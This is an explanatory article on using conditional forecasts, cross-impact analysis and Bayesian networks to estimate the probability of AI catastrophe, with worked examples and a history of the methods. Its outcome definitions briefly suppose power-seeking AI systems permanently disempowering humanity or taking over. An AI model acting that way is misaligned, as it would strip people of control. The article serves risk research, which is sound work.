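# Can networks of conditional forecasts coherently map pathways to AI catastrophe?

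## What a network of conditional forecasts is

A network of conditional forecasts is a set of probability judgements about future events, linked so that analysts can calculate the probability of a final outcome from them. Each judgement answers a question like "how likely is this event if that one happens?" Analysts have long used such networks in medical diagnosis, insurance and intelligence work. In the 2020s forecasters began using them to estimate how likely artificial intelligence (AI) is to cause a catastrophe, up to and including human extinction.

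Public discussion of AI catastrophe usually relies on a single probability, nicknamed p(doom). Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, describes such figures as experts' best guesses in the absence of much empirical evidence. These guesses are hard to use because two people who both put the chance at 10% may have quite different events in mind, and a government can't learn from either estimate what to watch for or change.

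Safety engineers faced a similar problem decades ago. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975 as the first large-scale attempt to estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure by splitting it into smaller, observable events. Its analysts used fault trees, which start from the accident and work back through the combinations of failures that could cause it. They also used event trees, which start from an initial mishap, such as a loss of coolant, and branch forward according to whether each safety system works. Both methods assume that analysts can list the ways a system might fail. That assumption is reasonable for a reactor but much less so for a general-purpose AI system operating in the open world, so forecasts of AI catastrophe rely far more on judgement.

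### What the map promises

One hope is that a network of conditional forecasts will give early warning. A forecast for 2100 can't be checked until then, but some events along the way will happen or fail to happen much sooner. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with climate change. If the ultimate question is whether more than 2 billion people will die or lose their homes because of climate change by 2100, the average global temperature in 2040 would be a useful indicator because it would shift a sensible forecast, though it would not settle the question. A good indicator must also have a fair chance of occurring, because an event that would transform the forecast but is extremely unlikely provides little information in expectation.

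A map might also show where to intervene. If every route to disaster passes through one difficult step, making that step harder probably reduces the risk more than spreading effort across the others. Jackson and colleagues list finding such bottlenecks among the uses of risk models. They also argue that drawing the model helps even before anyone adds numbers, because it exposes assumptions and gaps in the evidence. In the earlier *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), several of the same researchers proposed that such networks could help set measurable limits on acceptable risk, with AI-assisted phishing as their test case. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* describes another hoped-for use, estimating the value of policies that reduce the danger. To guide interventions, the links must represent causes as well as predict outcomes, because changing an indicator,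 such as a barometer reading, doesn't prevent the storm it predicts.

Conditional forecasts can also help show why people disagree. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 people whose forecasts were far apart. By the end, the median "concerned" participant put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the median "skeptic" put it at 0.12%. Suppose two people disagree about when AI will be able to improve its own code, but agree that this would be dangerous. If both are asked to assume that it has happened, their forecasts of catastrophe should converge. If the forecasts still differ, the disagreement has another source.

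*We Made a Map of the Doom Debate* (Herrington et al., 2026) describes a public tool built on this idea. Users fill in a shared probability tree, and the tool calculates which differences between two people's answers matter most. In one example, person A put the risk at 10% in a world with several powerful AIs, and person B put it at 15%. If A adopted B's estimate on that point alone, A's overall probability would move 2.2 percentage points towards B's. But readers objected to the tree itself. Some thought it irrelevant to ask whether an AI has an internal model of the catastrophe, and one wanted a question about how fast AI would advance. The project team conceded in a reply that parts of any shared structure will be meaningless to some people and essential to others. This limits the method because the calculation can only find disagreements about events included in the tree.

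### Probabilities for three invented events

Three made-up events are enough to define the terms. Let R be rapid AI progress, I a serious AI incident and C a catastrophe, all before some fixed date. A forecaster supplies five numbers:

- P(R) = 0.4
- P(I|R) = 0.5 and P(I|not R) = 0.1
- P(C|I) = 0.10 and P(C|not I) = 0.01

P(R) is a marginal probability, the chance of an event with nothing assumed about the others. P(I|R), read "the probability of I given R", is a conditional forecast. The forecaster also assumes that R affects C only through I. That is, rapid progress makes an incident more likely, but once the forecaster knows whether an incident has occurred, the pace of progress makes no further difference to the chance of catastrophe.

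To find the marginal probability of an incident, weight each conditional forecast by the chance that its condition holds:

P(I) = 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.26

The same step gives the probability of catastrophe:

P(C) = 0.26 × 0.10 + 0.74 × 0.01 = 0.0334, or 3.34%

If rapid progress were certain, the chance of an incident would rise to 0.5, and the chance of catastrophe would rise with it:

P(C|R) = 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.055, or 5.5%

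Without rapid progress, the figure would be 1.9%. Propagation means working out how a change in one event's probability changes the probabilities of the others.

Behind these sums lies a joint distribution, which gives a probability to every combination of the three events happening and not happening.

| R | I | C | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | 0.0200 |
| yes | yes | no | 0.1800 |
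| yes | no | yes | 0.0020 |
| yes | no | no | 0.1980 |
| no | yes | yes | 0.0060 |
| no | yes | no | 0.0540 |
| no | no | yes | 0.0054 |
| no | no | no | 0.5346 |

The eight rows sum to 1, and the four in which C happens sum to 0.0334. With the whole table, anyone can work out any probability involving the three events by adding rows and dividing. But a table for ten events would have 1,024 rows, which is more than any expert would agree to estimate.

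Bayes' rule reverses a conditional forecast: P(R|I) = P(I|R) × P(R) / P(I), which here is 0.5 × 0.4 / 0.26, or about 77%. News of a serious incident should therefore raise this forecaster's probability of rapid progress from 40% to 77%. A conditional probability can be very different from its reverse. Here, the probability of catastrophe given an incident is only 10%, while the probability of an incident given catastrophe is about 78%.

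A set of probabilities is coherent if at least one joint distribution satisfies all of them. Suppose the same forecaster, asked directly, puts the chance of catastrophe at 1%. The earlier answers imply a 2.6% chance that an incident and a catastrophe both occur, so the chance of catastrophe must be at least 2.6%. No eight-row table of joint probabilities can satisfy all the answers, so at least one of them has to change.

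When an expert's forecasts conflict, coherence alone does not show which one to revise. *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world*, a post describing work with Rajashree Agrawal, gives the example of an expert who first puts an outcome at 10%, then thinks through a related event and gives answers that imply 13%. The post takes the mismatch as a sign that considering the related event changed the expert's mind. That is a fair reading if the second answer reflects more thought than the first, but a less convincing one if the expert would have given yet another answer the next day.

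### Matrix, tree and network

Forecasters arrange conditional forecasts in three main ways, which differ in what they ask of people and in what they leave out.

A cross-impact matrix, a device from the 1960s, lists the same events down the side and across the top. Each cell shows how one event changes the probability of another. Some versions use scores in place of probabilities: *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (2026) describes a matrix of pairwise influence scores between the possible states of each factor. For the invented example, a matrix of probabilities would look like this:

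| If this happens | Probability of R | Probability of I | Probability of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing assumed | 40% | 26% | 3.34% |
| R | – | 50% | 5.5% |
| I | 77% | – | 10% |
| C | 66% | 78% | – |

These entries are coherent because they all come from one joint distribution. If an expert estimated each entry separately, the entries might contradict each other. Each cell gives the probability of one event conditional on one other, so the matrix does not include the probability of catastrophe given both rapid progress and an incident.

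A conditional tree is easier to explain. McCaslin and colleagues, who used such trees to study AI extinction risk, found that interviewees picked up the basics in around ten minutes. The researchers define a tree as a simplified Bayesian network in which each link, which need not be causal, gives the factor by which one event makes the next more or less likely. In their example, which uses invented numbers, learning that a person is vaccinated halves the probability that they will catch a disease. Learning next that they have been exposed multiplies it by 3.5, so the result is 1.75 times the starting probability. With the R, I, C numbers, learning of rapid progress multiplies the 3.34% chance of catastrophe by about 1.65, to 5.5%. Learning then of an incident multiplies it by about 1.82, to 10%. The order matters because the second factor applies to a forecast that already accounts for the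 first event.

A full Bayesian network is stricter. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) describes it as a diagram of arrows without loops, in which the probabilities for each event depend only on its parents, the events whose arrows lead into it. The invented example is the network R → I → C. It has no arrow from R to C because it assumes that once we know whether I happened, R doesn't change the probability of C. With that assumption, five numbers determine the whole joint distribution for the three events, instead of seven.

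The savings shrink as the number of arrows grows. An event with ten yes-or-no parents needs 1,024 conditional probabilities, one for each combination, and Jackson and colleagues count this growth among the method's main limits. Another is that the arrows cannot form a loop. A serious incident might lead governments to slow AI development, which would make further incidents less likely, but a basic network cannot represent this feedback. Modellers have to extend the network, for instance by treating progress before and after the incident as separate events.

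### What counts as a catastrophe

C can stand for several different outcomes. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes "doom" as a catch-all for several paths to catastrophe, and the estimates it collects don't all refer to the same outcome. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's 10–20% is the chance of human extinction, while the 25% from Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, is the chance that things go "really, really badly." Users of Herrington and colleagues' tool can set C to an existential catastrophe, the death of everyone or the use of a bioweapon.

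Formal studies are more precise, but they cover different outcomes. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2022) multiplied a chain of conditional probabilities to estimate about a 5% chance that humanity would be permanently disempowered by 2070. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) surveyed a panel of experts about the death of a tenth of humanity. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about harms starting at around a million deaths. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, uses a much lower threshold still.

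| Source | What counts as the catastrophe |
|---|---|
| McCaslin and colleagues | Fewer than 5,000 people alive at any time before 2100, with AI as a proximate cause |
| Rosenberg and colleagues | Extinction, or a collapse beginning before 2100 that keeps the population under 1 million, or world output under $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years |
| Carlsmith | AI systems permanently disempower humanity by 2070 |
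| Forecasting Research Institute | More than 10% of the people alive die within five years |
| Saeri and colleagues | For example, more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on a civilisational scale |
| California SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage |

An AI takeover that left billions of people alive in a growing economy would meet Carlsmith's definition but not Rosenberg and colleagues'. Saeri and colleagues' scale puts permanent authoritarian rule in the same category as 1 million deaths, but they acknowledge that it may be closer in severity to 100 million deaths.

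The choice of outcome changes the forecasts a lot, even when the forecasters stay the same. Rosenberg and colleagues' skeptics gave a 0.12% chance of existential catastrophe and a 1% chance of AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years. The concerned group gave 20% and 32%, respectively. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in a single event by 2050. The median chance of a tenth of humanity dying by then was 1% if AI progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid.

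Comparisons across studies are even less reliable. Saeri and colleagues' experts gave 18 of 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic results by late 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts put AI catastrophe by 2030 at 1%, even assuming rapid progress. The gap between these figures doesn't reliably show how much more worried one panel is than the other, because the studies use different thresholds. Saeri and colleagues also report averages, which a few very high answers can raise, while the Institute reports medians.

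### Four tests

Once the outcome is specified, a reader can ask four questions about a figure like 3.34%. The first is whether the numbers behind it are coherent. Those of the forecaster who separately put C at 1% are not. The second is whether the numbers determine an answer. The five in the example are enough to determine P(C), but determining P(C|R) also requires the assumption that R affects C only through I. Without that assumption, the chance of catastrophe given rapid progress could be anything from zero to 8.35%. The third is whether the calculation is sound, or whether it counts the same influence twice or relies on a shortcut that changes the result. The fourth is whether the forecasts are accurate, since coherent numbers can all be wrong. Nobody will be able to score a forecast of extinction by 2100 in time to use the score, so evidence of accuracy has to come from forecasts about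 nearer events and other subjects.

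## Cross-impact analysis from 1966 to the present

Since 1968, forecasters have used computers to combine judgements about linked events, with a family of methods called cross-impact analysis. The early versions accepted incoherent answers and could count the same influence twice. Attempts to fix these faults led to several of the designs in use today, including some that researchers apply to AI.

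### From a card game to a computer program

Cross-impact analysis began as a response to a weakness in Delphi studies, which usually forecast each event separately. In these studies, experts answer questions anonymously, see a summary of the panel's answers and then revise their own. Computer Sciences Corporation's *Study Plan to Identify Long Term National Telecommunications Needs and Priorities* (1974), a handbook for NASA, cautions that separate forecasts can mislead when one event changes the likelihood of another, and points to cross-impact analysis as a remedy.

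*Cross-Impact Method* (Gordon, 1994) traces the idea to 1966, when Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer, one of Delphi's developers, wondered whether forecasters could work from opinions about how future events affect each other. They first tried it in a card game called Future, which the Kaiser Aluminum and Chemical Company gave away as a promotion. Each card named an event and gave its probability, based largely on Gordon and Helmer's own judgement. Players rolled a 20-sided die to decide whether the event happened. If it did, they turned the card over and read its effects, for instance that event 12 was now 10 percent more likely and event 53 15 percent less likely. Players could also invest in an event to make it more likely. The best investment might be an obscure early event that raised the chances of the one they wanted.

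In 1968 Gordon and a colleague named Hayward programmed the game on a computer at the University of California, Los Angeles. Their procedure had six steps:

1. List the events. Most later studies used between 10 and 40.
2. Estimate the initial probability of each event by some future date.
3. For every pair, judge whether the first event would make the second more or less likely, and how strongly.
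4. Draw an event in random order and compare its probability with a random number to decide whether it happens.
5. If it happens, update the probabilities of the other events. If it doesn't, leave them alone.
6. Continue until every event is settled, then start again with the original probabilities and repeat the whole play many times.

An event's revised probability is the share of plays in which it happens. To test a policy, the analyst raises the initial probability of the event the policy would promote, reruns the program and compares the results.

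*Development and Evaluation of Cross-Impact Analysis as a Crisis Decision-Aid* (Schindler, 1979) describes the first two demonstrations of the method. One covered the past US decision to deploy Minuteman nuclear missiles, and the other covered the future of transport. Gordon and Hayward supplied all the estimates themselves and ran the program 1,000 times. The program first settled the events that obviously had to come before others, and otherwise chose the order at random.

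A thousand plays is too few to estimate the probability of rare outcomes. An event with a probability of 0.12%, the skeptics' median for an existential catastrophe in Rosenberg and colleagues' study, would occur in about one of them. In *A probabilistic cross-impact methodology for explorative scenario analysis*, Roponen and Salo (2023) likewise criticize simulation in general because random sampling estimates unlikely scenarios least well, and these can have the worst consequences. Faster computers have made this much less of a problem, since a million plays now take almost no computing time, but more plays do not fix the other faults.

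### The quadratic update rule

Step 5 needs a formula for turning a judgement such as "strongly encourages" into a new probability. Gordon and Hayward chose a quadratic that leaves an impossible event impossible and a certain event certain. Rearranged, it reads:

P′ = P + k × S × (t − m)/t × P × (1 − P)

P is the current probability of the affected event, and P′ is its new probability. The sign k is +1 if the event that has just happened encourages the other and −1 if it discourages it. S is the strength of the effect, from 0 to 1. The forecast covers a period of length t, and the first event happens at time m, so an event early in the period has more effect than a late one. (Schindler prints the signs the other way round, which would make an encouraging event lower the probability.)

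Take the invented forecaster who puts the chance of a serious AI incident at 26%. Suppose rapid AI progress arrives five years into a 20-year period and encourages incidents with a strength of 0.8:

P′ = 0.26 + 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.26 × 0.74 = 0.375, or 37.5%

If rapid progress discouraged incidents with the same strength, the probability would fall to 14.5%.

Gordon and Hayward admitted that they chose the quadratic because it was convenient and seemed intuitively right. They saw little justification for assuming that strength and time have linear effects. Selwyn Enzer, who developed later versions of the method, objected that the rule arbitrarily limits how far a probability can move. It allows the largest change for an event at 50%, and an event at 20% can't rise above 36%, however strong the encouragement.

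The limit is worse for unlikely events, because under this rule no single event can double a probability. The invented forecaster puts the chance of catastrophe at 3.34% and believes that an incident would raise it to 10%. With the strength at its maximum and no delay, the rule gives 6.6%. Using the rule to study AI extinction would therefore mean assuming, before consulting any experts, that no single warning sign could triple the risk.

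Enzer replaced the quadratic with a rule that multiplies odds, and Gordon's 1994 account uses odds too. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so a probability of 20% means odds of 0.25. Multiplying those odds by 20 gives 5, or a probability of 83%. The rule can represent any change and never produces a probability above 100%. But Enzer assumed that one event multiplies another's odds by the same factor whatever else has happened. If two events are signs of the same underlying trend, the second should add little once the first has occurred, but the rule applies both factors in full.

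### Initial probabilities and the order of events

In the 1968 program, an event that failed to happen had no effect on the others. Suppose the forecaster's 26% for an incident already allows for the chance of rapid progress. If the program always settles rapid progress first, the incident rises to 37.5% in the 40% of plays where rapid progress happens and stays at 26% in the rest, for an average of 30.6%. If the program always settles the incident first, the average is 26%, and if the order is random, it is about 28.3%. The probability rises without any new information because the program counts the influence of rapid progress twice.

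Whether this is an error depends on what the forecaster meant by 26%. Gordon distinguishes two ways of reading an initial probability. An expert might judge each event assuming that none of the others has happened, in which case the program should adjust the figure. Or the expert might already have taken the other events into account, in which case the program should return roughly the initial figures, and a large difference suggests that the judgements are inconsistent. Gordon calls the second reading more elegant and says that analysts use it frequently. Enzer argued that ignoring non-occurrence made the ambiguity worse, because the method then never removed the influences that experts had already included.

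Later programs therefore lower an event's probability when another event that would have made it more likely does not happen. In the example, the probability of the incident would have to fall to 18.3% without rapid progress for the two cases to average 26%. Analysts can calculate this figure from the expert's other answers, so the expert does not need to answer a second set of questions.

That repair doesn't remove the effect of order. Gordon's 1994 account includes an illustrative five-event study of the chemical industry, in which one event is greater government intervention in innovation. To see what intervention would do, the analyst sets its probability to 100% and runs the program. The study's invented experts had already answered that question directly.

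| Event | Initial probability | Experts' answer if intervention happens | Program's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of plastics expands sixfold | 15% | 10% | 13% |
| Computers do much of chemical research | 25% | 35% | 30% |
| Industry expands into textiles | 10% | 7% | 9% |
| Returns on conventional research decline | 20% | 40% | 29% |

Every figure in the last column is about halfway between the two before it because the program takes the events in random order. In half of the plays it decides the other event before it decides intervention, so intervention can't affect the other event. Gordon reads the last row as the main consequence of intervention, a rise from 20% to 29%, although the experts had said it would rise to 40%.

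The program's answer is defensible if the random order represents the real order of events. Intervention would then sometimes come too late to matter, so averaging over early and late interventions would be reasonable. But the experts' 40% must then be conditional on intervention coming first, and the average relies on an assumption no expert made, that intervention is equally likely to come first or second. A government considering intervention this year would want the 40% rather than the average.

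### Effects that break Bayes' rule

Gordon recommends checking each answer against the limits set by probability theory. If one event has a 50% chance and another has a 60% chance, there is at least a 10% chance that both happen. The chance of the first given the second must therefore be between 17% and 83%. An expert who says zero has made inconsistent judgements, and Gordon leaves it to the participants to decide which to change.

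Many inconsistent estimates satisfy these limits. In the chemical industry study, wider use of plastics raises the chance of government intervention from 20% to 30%, while intervention lowers the chance of wider plastics use from 15% to 10%. Both answers are within Gordon's limits, but the first implies that both events happen in 4.5% of futures (15% × 30%), and the second implies 2% (20% × 10%). By Bayes' rule, if one event makes another more likely, the second must also make the first more likely, so no joint distribution fits both answers.

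The pair does make sense as a description of causes, though. More plastic means more pollution and more demand for regulation, and regulation then restrains the use of plastic. The critics Mitchell and Tydeman, whose work Schindler reviews, found that people often interpreted the questions causally. Asked for the chance of B if A occurs, they gave the chance of B if A occurs *first*. The chance that A happens and leads to B needn't equal the chance that B happens and leads to A, so these answers can break Bayes' rule without any mistake by the expert. Mitchell and Tydeman also reported that participants were often confused about what the questions meant.

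Enzer and Alter blamed the confusion on questions that gave no real order of events and didn't separate correlation from causation. They concluded that conditional probabilities don't apply directly to causal questions. An analyst can collect conditional probabilities, which must satisfy Bayes' rule, or causal effects, which require a model of timing. The early programs collected estimates that fell somewhere between the two and ignored the distinction when using them.

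In *Some probability problems associated with cross-impact analysis*, the statisticians Jackson and Lawton (1976) set out the conditions for an admissible set of probabilities and concluded that the method had too many problems to be used quantitatively in its existing form. They still recommended it for promoting discussion and thought that some results could serve as a rough guide. In the same year, the journal *Futures* published comments by Kelly and by McLean, who asked in his title whether cross-impact forecasting had a future.

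Gordon gave a partial reply in 1994. He accepted that researchers still didn't know how best to ask about conditional probabilities or what to do with incoherent answers, and that important effects may involve three or more events at once. But he found inconsistencies useful. People who discover that two of their own judgements can't both be right have to rethink how the events are connected, and Gordon counted this learning among the method's main benefits. Jackson and Lawton could have agreed, since this learning is a reason to fill in the matrix but gives no support to the probabilities the program produces.

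### Attempts to restore coherence

Norman Dalkey, who had helped to develop Delphi, made the method more rigorous in the early 1970s by filling the matrix with conditional probabilities instead of scores. Analysts can then check every pair of events exactly against Bayes' rule. Jackson and Lawton noticed that half of the matrix therefore determines the other half, so an analyst can ask only half of the questions, or ask all of them and use the second half as a check. Dalkey also showed how to find scenario probabilities that fit a consistent matrix, where a scenario specifies whether each event happens. However, a matrix can pass the Bayes' rule check for every pair and still fit no joint distribution.

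In 1972, Murray Turoff instead assumed that experts were consistent. His program showed them the results of their estimates and let them make changes until the model behaved as they expected. It used the logarithm of each event's odds, which rose or fell in proportion to the probability of each event influencing it. He also included a separate term for influences outside the list of events, which other versions left out.

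The drawback was that the answers no longer had to obey the ordinary rules of probability. If the chance of an incident is 26% overall and 50% with rapid progress, Turoff's formula gives about 15% without rapid progress. The average of the two cases, weighted by their probabilities, would then be 29%, when it should equal the overall 26%. Turoff argued that such violations were acceptable, but Mitchell and Tydeman disagreed. They thought people were answering a question about the order of events, and that analysts using the method should ask that question explicitly.

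Turoff also replaced random drawing with a fixed rule. The program first settles the event whose probability is closest to 0% or 100%, updates the rest, and repeats this until it has a single scenario. Schindler saw little reason to think that the most likely event would come first, especially in a crisis, which by definition involves surprise. The rule is particularly unsuitable for catastrophes, because the program would rule out an outcome with a starting probability of 3% in one of its first steps.

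Duperrin and Godet expected experts to contradict themselves, so SMIC, the method they introduced in 1974, finds the coherent set of probabilities closest to the experts' answers. Experts estimate each event's initial probability, its probability if each other event happens, and its probability if each other event doesn't. The program then assigns a probability to every scenario, minimizing the sum of the squared differences between the experts' answers and the figures implied by the scenario probabilities.

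An example with two events shows how this works. Suppose an expert gives both A and B a 50% chance. The expert then says that A has an 80% chance if B happens and 30% if it doesn't, while B has a 60% chance if A happens and 30% if it doesn't. From the first set of answers, both events happen in 40% of futures (80% × 50%). From the second, they do so in 30% (60% × 50%). The best fit splits the difference:

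| Scenario | Fitted probability |
|---|---|
| Both A and B | 35% |
| A only | 15% |
| B only | 15% |
| Neither | 35% |

Each event now has a 70% chance if the other happens. These numbers are coherent, but the expert never gave 70% as an answer to any question. Averaging the two answers makes sense only if they are equally unreliable, and the squared gaps don't show whether they are.

With more events, the fit also no longer has a unique solution. Six events have 64 scenarios, but questions about single events and pairs can determine at most 21 separate quantities, so many sets of scenario probabilities fit the experts' answers equally well. Duperrin and Godet chose the set that makes the leading scenario as probable as possible. Planners like the clear ranking this gives, but part of the clarity comes from the selection rule, not from the experts. Godet's worked cases include a 1974 study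 of air traffic in Paris up to 1990 and a 1977 study of nuclear power.

In 2021, Salo and colleagues instead asked experts how many times more likely one event becomes if another is known to happen. They call this ratio, P(A|B)/P(A), a cross-impact multiplier. It is the same in both directions, so each pair of events needs only one number, and a contradiction like the one between plastics and intervention can't arise. Since rapid progress multiplies the invented forecaster's chance of catastrophe by 1.65, learning that a catastrophe had happened would raise the chance of rapid progress by the same factor, from 40% to 66%. The multiplier can't be more than 2.5 in this case, because the chance of rapid progress can't go above 100%.

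The multiplier doesn't depend on which event comes first. Roponen and Salo point out that learning of B can change the probability of A even if B comes after A. This settles the old ambiguity between evidence and cause, because the multiplier is defined by evidence. A multiplier alone therefore can't show what a policy would achieve.

Roponen and Salo's method allows each factor to have several outcomes, whereas the early programs only handled events that either happen or don't. Their example is an imaginary island choosing its energy supply, where three levels of nuclear power, four of renewables and three of storage make 36 scenarios. The method estimates a probability for each scenario by solving a series of optimisation problems, even if some of the experts' statements conflict. Unlike a simulation, the method gives the same probabilities every time it is run on the same statements. They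 also applied it to a real case, the effects of 3D printing on the Finnish Defence Forces, and turned the scenario probabilities into a Bayesian network for exploring what-if questions.

They prefer multipliers partly because people seem to be better at judging relative sizes than at giving numerical values. As evidence, they cite a 1992 paper by Gallistel and Gelman on counting and basic arithmetic. Judging that a treaty would halve the risk of an AI catastrophe is a different kind of task, and expert forecasters might be no better at it than at estimating the risk directly.

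### Scenarios without probabilities

Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle's cross-impact balances, published in 2006, avoid these difficulties by not using probabilities. Cascade Institute's *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis (CIB)* describes the procedure. Analysts list the main variables of a system and the states each can take, and score how strongly each state promotes or inhibits every state of the other variables. They then look for stable futures, in which the states support each other.

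To test a scenario, the analyst adds up the scores that each possible state of each variable receives from the rest of the scenario. A variable passes if its state in the scenario has the highest total or ties for it. A scenario is self-consistent when all its variables pass.

Suppose AI progress is fast or slow, incidents are frequent or rare, and regulation is strict or loose. Fast progress promotes frequent incidents (+2) and inhibits rare ones (−2), and slow progress does the reverse. With the same scores, frequent incidents promote strict regulation and rare ones promote loose regulation, while strict regulation promotes slow progress and loose regulation promotes fast progress. In the scenario with fast progress, frequent incidents and strict regulation, incidents and regulation both pass, but strict regulation gives slow progress +2 and fast progress −2, so the scenario fails. The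 other seven combinations fail too, because fast progress leads to slow progress through frequent incidents and strict regulation, and slow progress leads back to fast progress through rare incidents and loose regulation.

A fourth variable, intense rivalry between AI companies, adds 3 to the score for fast progress and subtracts 3 from the score for slow progress, bringing the totals to +1 and −1. Fast progress with frequent incidents and strict regulation then becomes self-consistent, and no other combination is self-consistent while rivalry stays intense. Unlike a basic Bayesian network, the method can handle such loops, which is an advantage for questions about how governments and companies react to each other.

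But the result doesn't include a probability. A self-consistent scenario might be very unlikely, and a disaster might happen while the system is passing through an unstable state. Analysts also have to choose the scores, and a small change can alter the result. If rivalry gave fast progress +1 and slow progress −1, the example would again have no stable future. Roponen and Salo say that such methods are easy to use and good for exploration, but that analysts can't combine them with probabilistic risk analysis. Analysts can use them to describe how a path to catastrophe might be self-consistent, but not to produce a figure comparable with Carlsmith's 5%.

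### The record of predictive accuracy

The case for cross-impact forecasting depends on the assumption that people judge conditional probabilities better than unconditional ones. In his 1994 account, nearly three decades after inventing the method, Gordon still called this assumption unproved and left open whether the separate conditional judgements are easier to make or more accurate.

The early demonstrations couldn't settle that question. Gordon and Hayward knew how the Minuteman decision had turned out when they chose their numbers. In their transport study, fast underground trains were the form of transport whose chances rose most once the program had taken the other events into account. That finding describes the matrix, and nobody can score it without a probability that the same people gave before they saw the results. Several of the later applications that Gordon mentions covered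 periods that have now ended, including the study of Paris air traffic and a 1990 exercise on the European car industry up to 2000. Gordon describes their purpose but doesn't report how their forecasts turned out.

Accuracy also plays little part in comparisons between versions. Schindler drew up 14 criteria for choosing a version, including the number of estimates, the type of calculation and whether the procedure was logical. None concerns whether earlier forecasts came true. *AXIOM Method for Cross-Impact Modeling and Analysis* (Panula-Ontto, 2016) compares eight techniques by how they express interactions, whether they calculate probabilities, how they represent events and whether they include time. The paper also notes that cross-impact methods are little known and rarely used, and suggests that poor software and unclear documentation may be the reason.

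A fair test would be simple to design. One group of experts would forecast a set of events directly, a similar group would fill in a cross-impact matrix for the same events, and researchers would score both sets of probabilities once the outcomes were known. Even Jackson and Lawton accepted that the method is useful for provoking thought, but without such a comparison, that usefulness doesn't show whether its probabilities are any better than direct guesses.

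### Cross-impact analysis applied to AI

In 2023 Koessler and Schuett proposed that AI companies adopt the method. Their paper, *Risk Assessment at AGI Companies*, reviews techniques from other safety-critical industries and suggests how companies trying to build artificial general intelligence could use them to assess catastrophic risks. It includes cross-impact analysis, along with Delphi and causal mapping, as a technique for analysing risks that a company has already identified. The method suits that purpose better than forecasting the date or probability of a catastrophe. A company could list its safeguards and the failures it fears, and see which safeguards would affect the most failures. But it would have to ask about causes and specify the order of events. Otherwise the program might halve the apparent benefit of a safeguard, as it halved the effect of intervention in Gordon's example.

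Kilian, Ventura and Bailey's 2023 study of risks from advanced AI, published in *Futures*, belongs to the same tradition of scenario research. They surveyed experts about the likelihood and impact of different features of the future, such as whether one powerful AI system or many would dominate, and offered a framework for building alternative scenarios. Separate ratings of each feature don't determine how likely a whole scenario is. If experts give a 50% chance to a single dominant system and a 50% chance to a failure to control AI, the chance of both could be anywhere from 0 to 50%, so an analyst still has to find out which features tend to occur together.

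A cross-impact matrix needs a conditional judgement for every ordered pair of events, so 10 events require 90 judgements and 40 events require 1,560. At a minute per judgement, the larger matrix would take 26 hours, and Gordon recognised that experts could find the work tedious. Using language models as the experts, as the 2026 work on AI-simulated panels does, is attractive because a model can fill in the matrix in minutes. It can then repeat the exercise with different instructions to show which entries are stable.

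Speed makes larger matrices practical, but evidence of accuracy is still missing. Twenty simulated experts running on one model share the same training, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among 20 people who learned about the subject in different ways. The 2026 panels also produce influence scores rather than probabilities, so their scenarios can suggest how events might combine to lead to a catastrophe, but the probability of that catastrophe has to be estimated from another source.

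## What pairwise probabilities determine and what they leave open

A cross-impact matrix covers events two at a time, but a route to catastrophe usually requires several events to happen together. Pairwise probabilities can contradict each other even when each pair looks reasonable on its own. If they are consistent, they can still leave the probability of the whole route almost completely undetermined.

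### Counting the unknowns

A set of n yes-or-no events has 2ⁿ possible scenarios. Their probabilities sum to 1, so the joint distribution has 2ⁿ − 1 free numbers. The marginal probabilities supply n numbers, and each of the n(n − 1)/2 pairs supplies one more, because P(A|B) and the two marginals determine P(B|A).

| Events | Numbers from marginals and pairs | Numbers in the joint distribution |
|---|---|---|
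| 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 6 | 7 |
| 5 | 15 | 31 |
| 10 | 55 | 1,023 |
| 40 | 820 | about 1.1 trillion |

Even a complete and coherent matrix for ten events leaves 968 numbers undetermined, all of which concern three or more events at once. The gap is wider when events have more than two outcomes. In Roponen and Salo's study of 3D printing, 11 factors with three outcomes each made 177,147 scenarios, and experts could have given at most 495 pairwise multipliers.

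### What each pair must satisfy

Any two events A and B have to obey three rules:

- P(A|B) × P(B) = P(B|A) × P(A), which is Bayes' rule rearranged.
- P(A|B) ≤ P(A)/P(B), since A and B can't happen together more often than A happens.
- P(A|not B) = [P(A) − P(A|B) × P(B)] / [1 − P(B)], since the cases with and without B must average to P(A).

The invented forecaster gives rapid progress a 40% chance and an incident a 26% chance. The chance of an incident given rapid progress can therefore be at most 65%. If the forecaster puts that chance at 50%, the chance of an incident without rapid progress has to be 10%. If the forecaster puts it at 70%, the chance without rapid progress would have to be about −3%, which is impossible.

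The second rule matters a great deal for catastrophes because it prevents a likely event from multiplying a small risk by much. Suppose someone puts the chance of extinction at 0.12% and the chance of a warning sign at 20%. Seeing the sign can raise their extinction forecast to 0.6% at most. If they say it would raise the forecast to 1%, the cases where the sign appears would alone contribute 0.2% to the overall risk, more than the 0.12% they gave for the total.

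Experts do break these rules. In Roponen and Salo's workshop, the experts judged that stable growth in the 3D-printing industry would make some of the possible falls in printing costs more likely and none less likely. But the listed outcomes covered all the possibilities, so if some became more likely, others had to become less likely. In *Using cross-impact analysis for probabilistic risk assessment*, Salo, Tosoni and colleagues give a quick test for such errors. The multipliers for all of a factor's outcomes, weighted by the outcomes' probabilities, must average 1.

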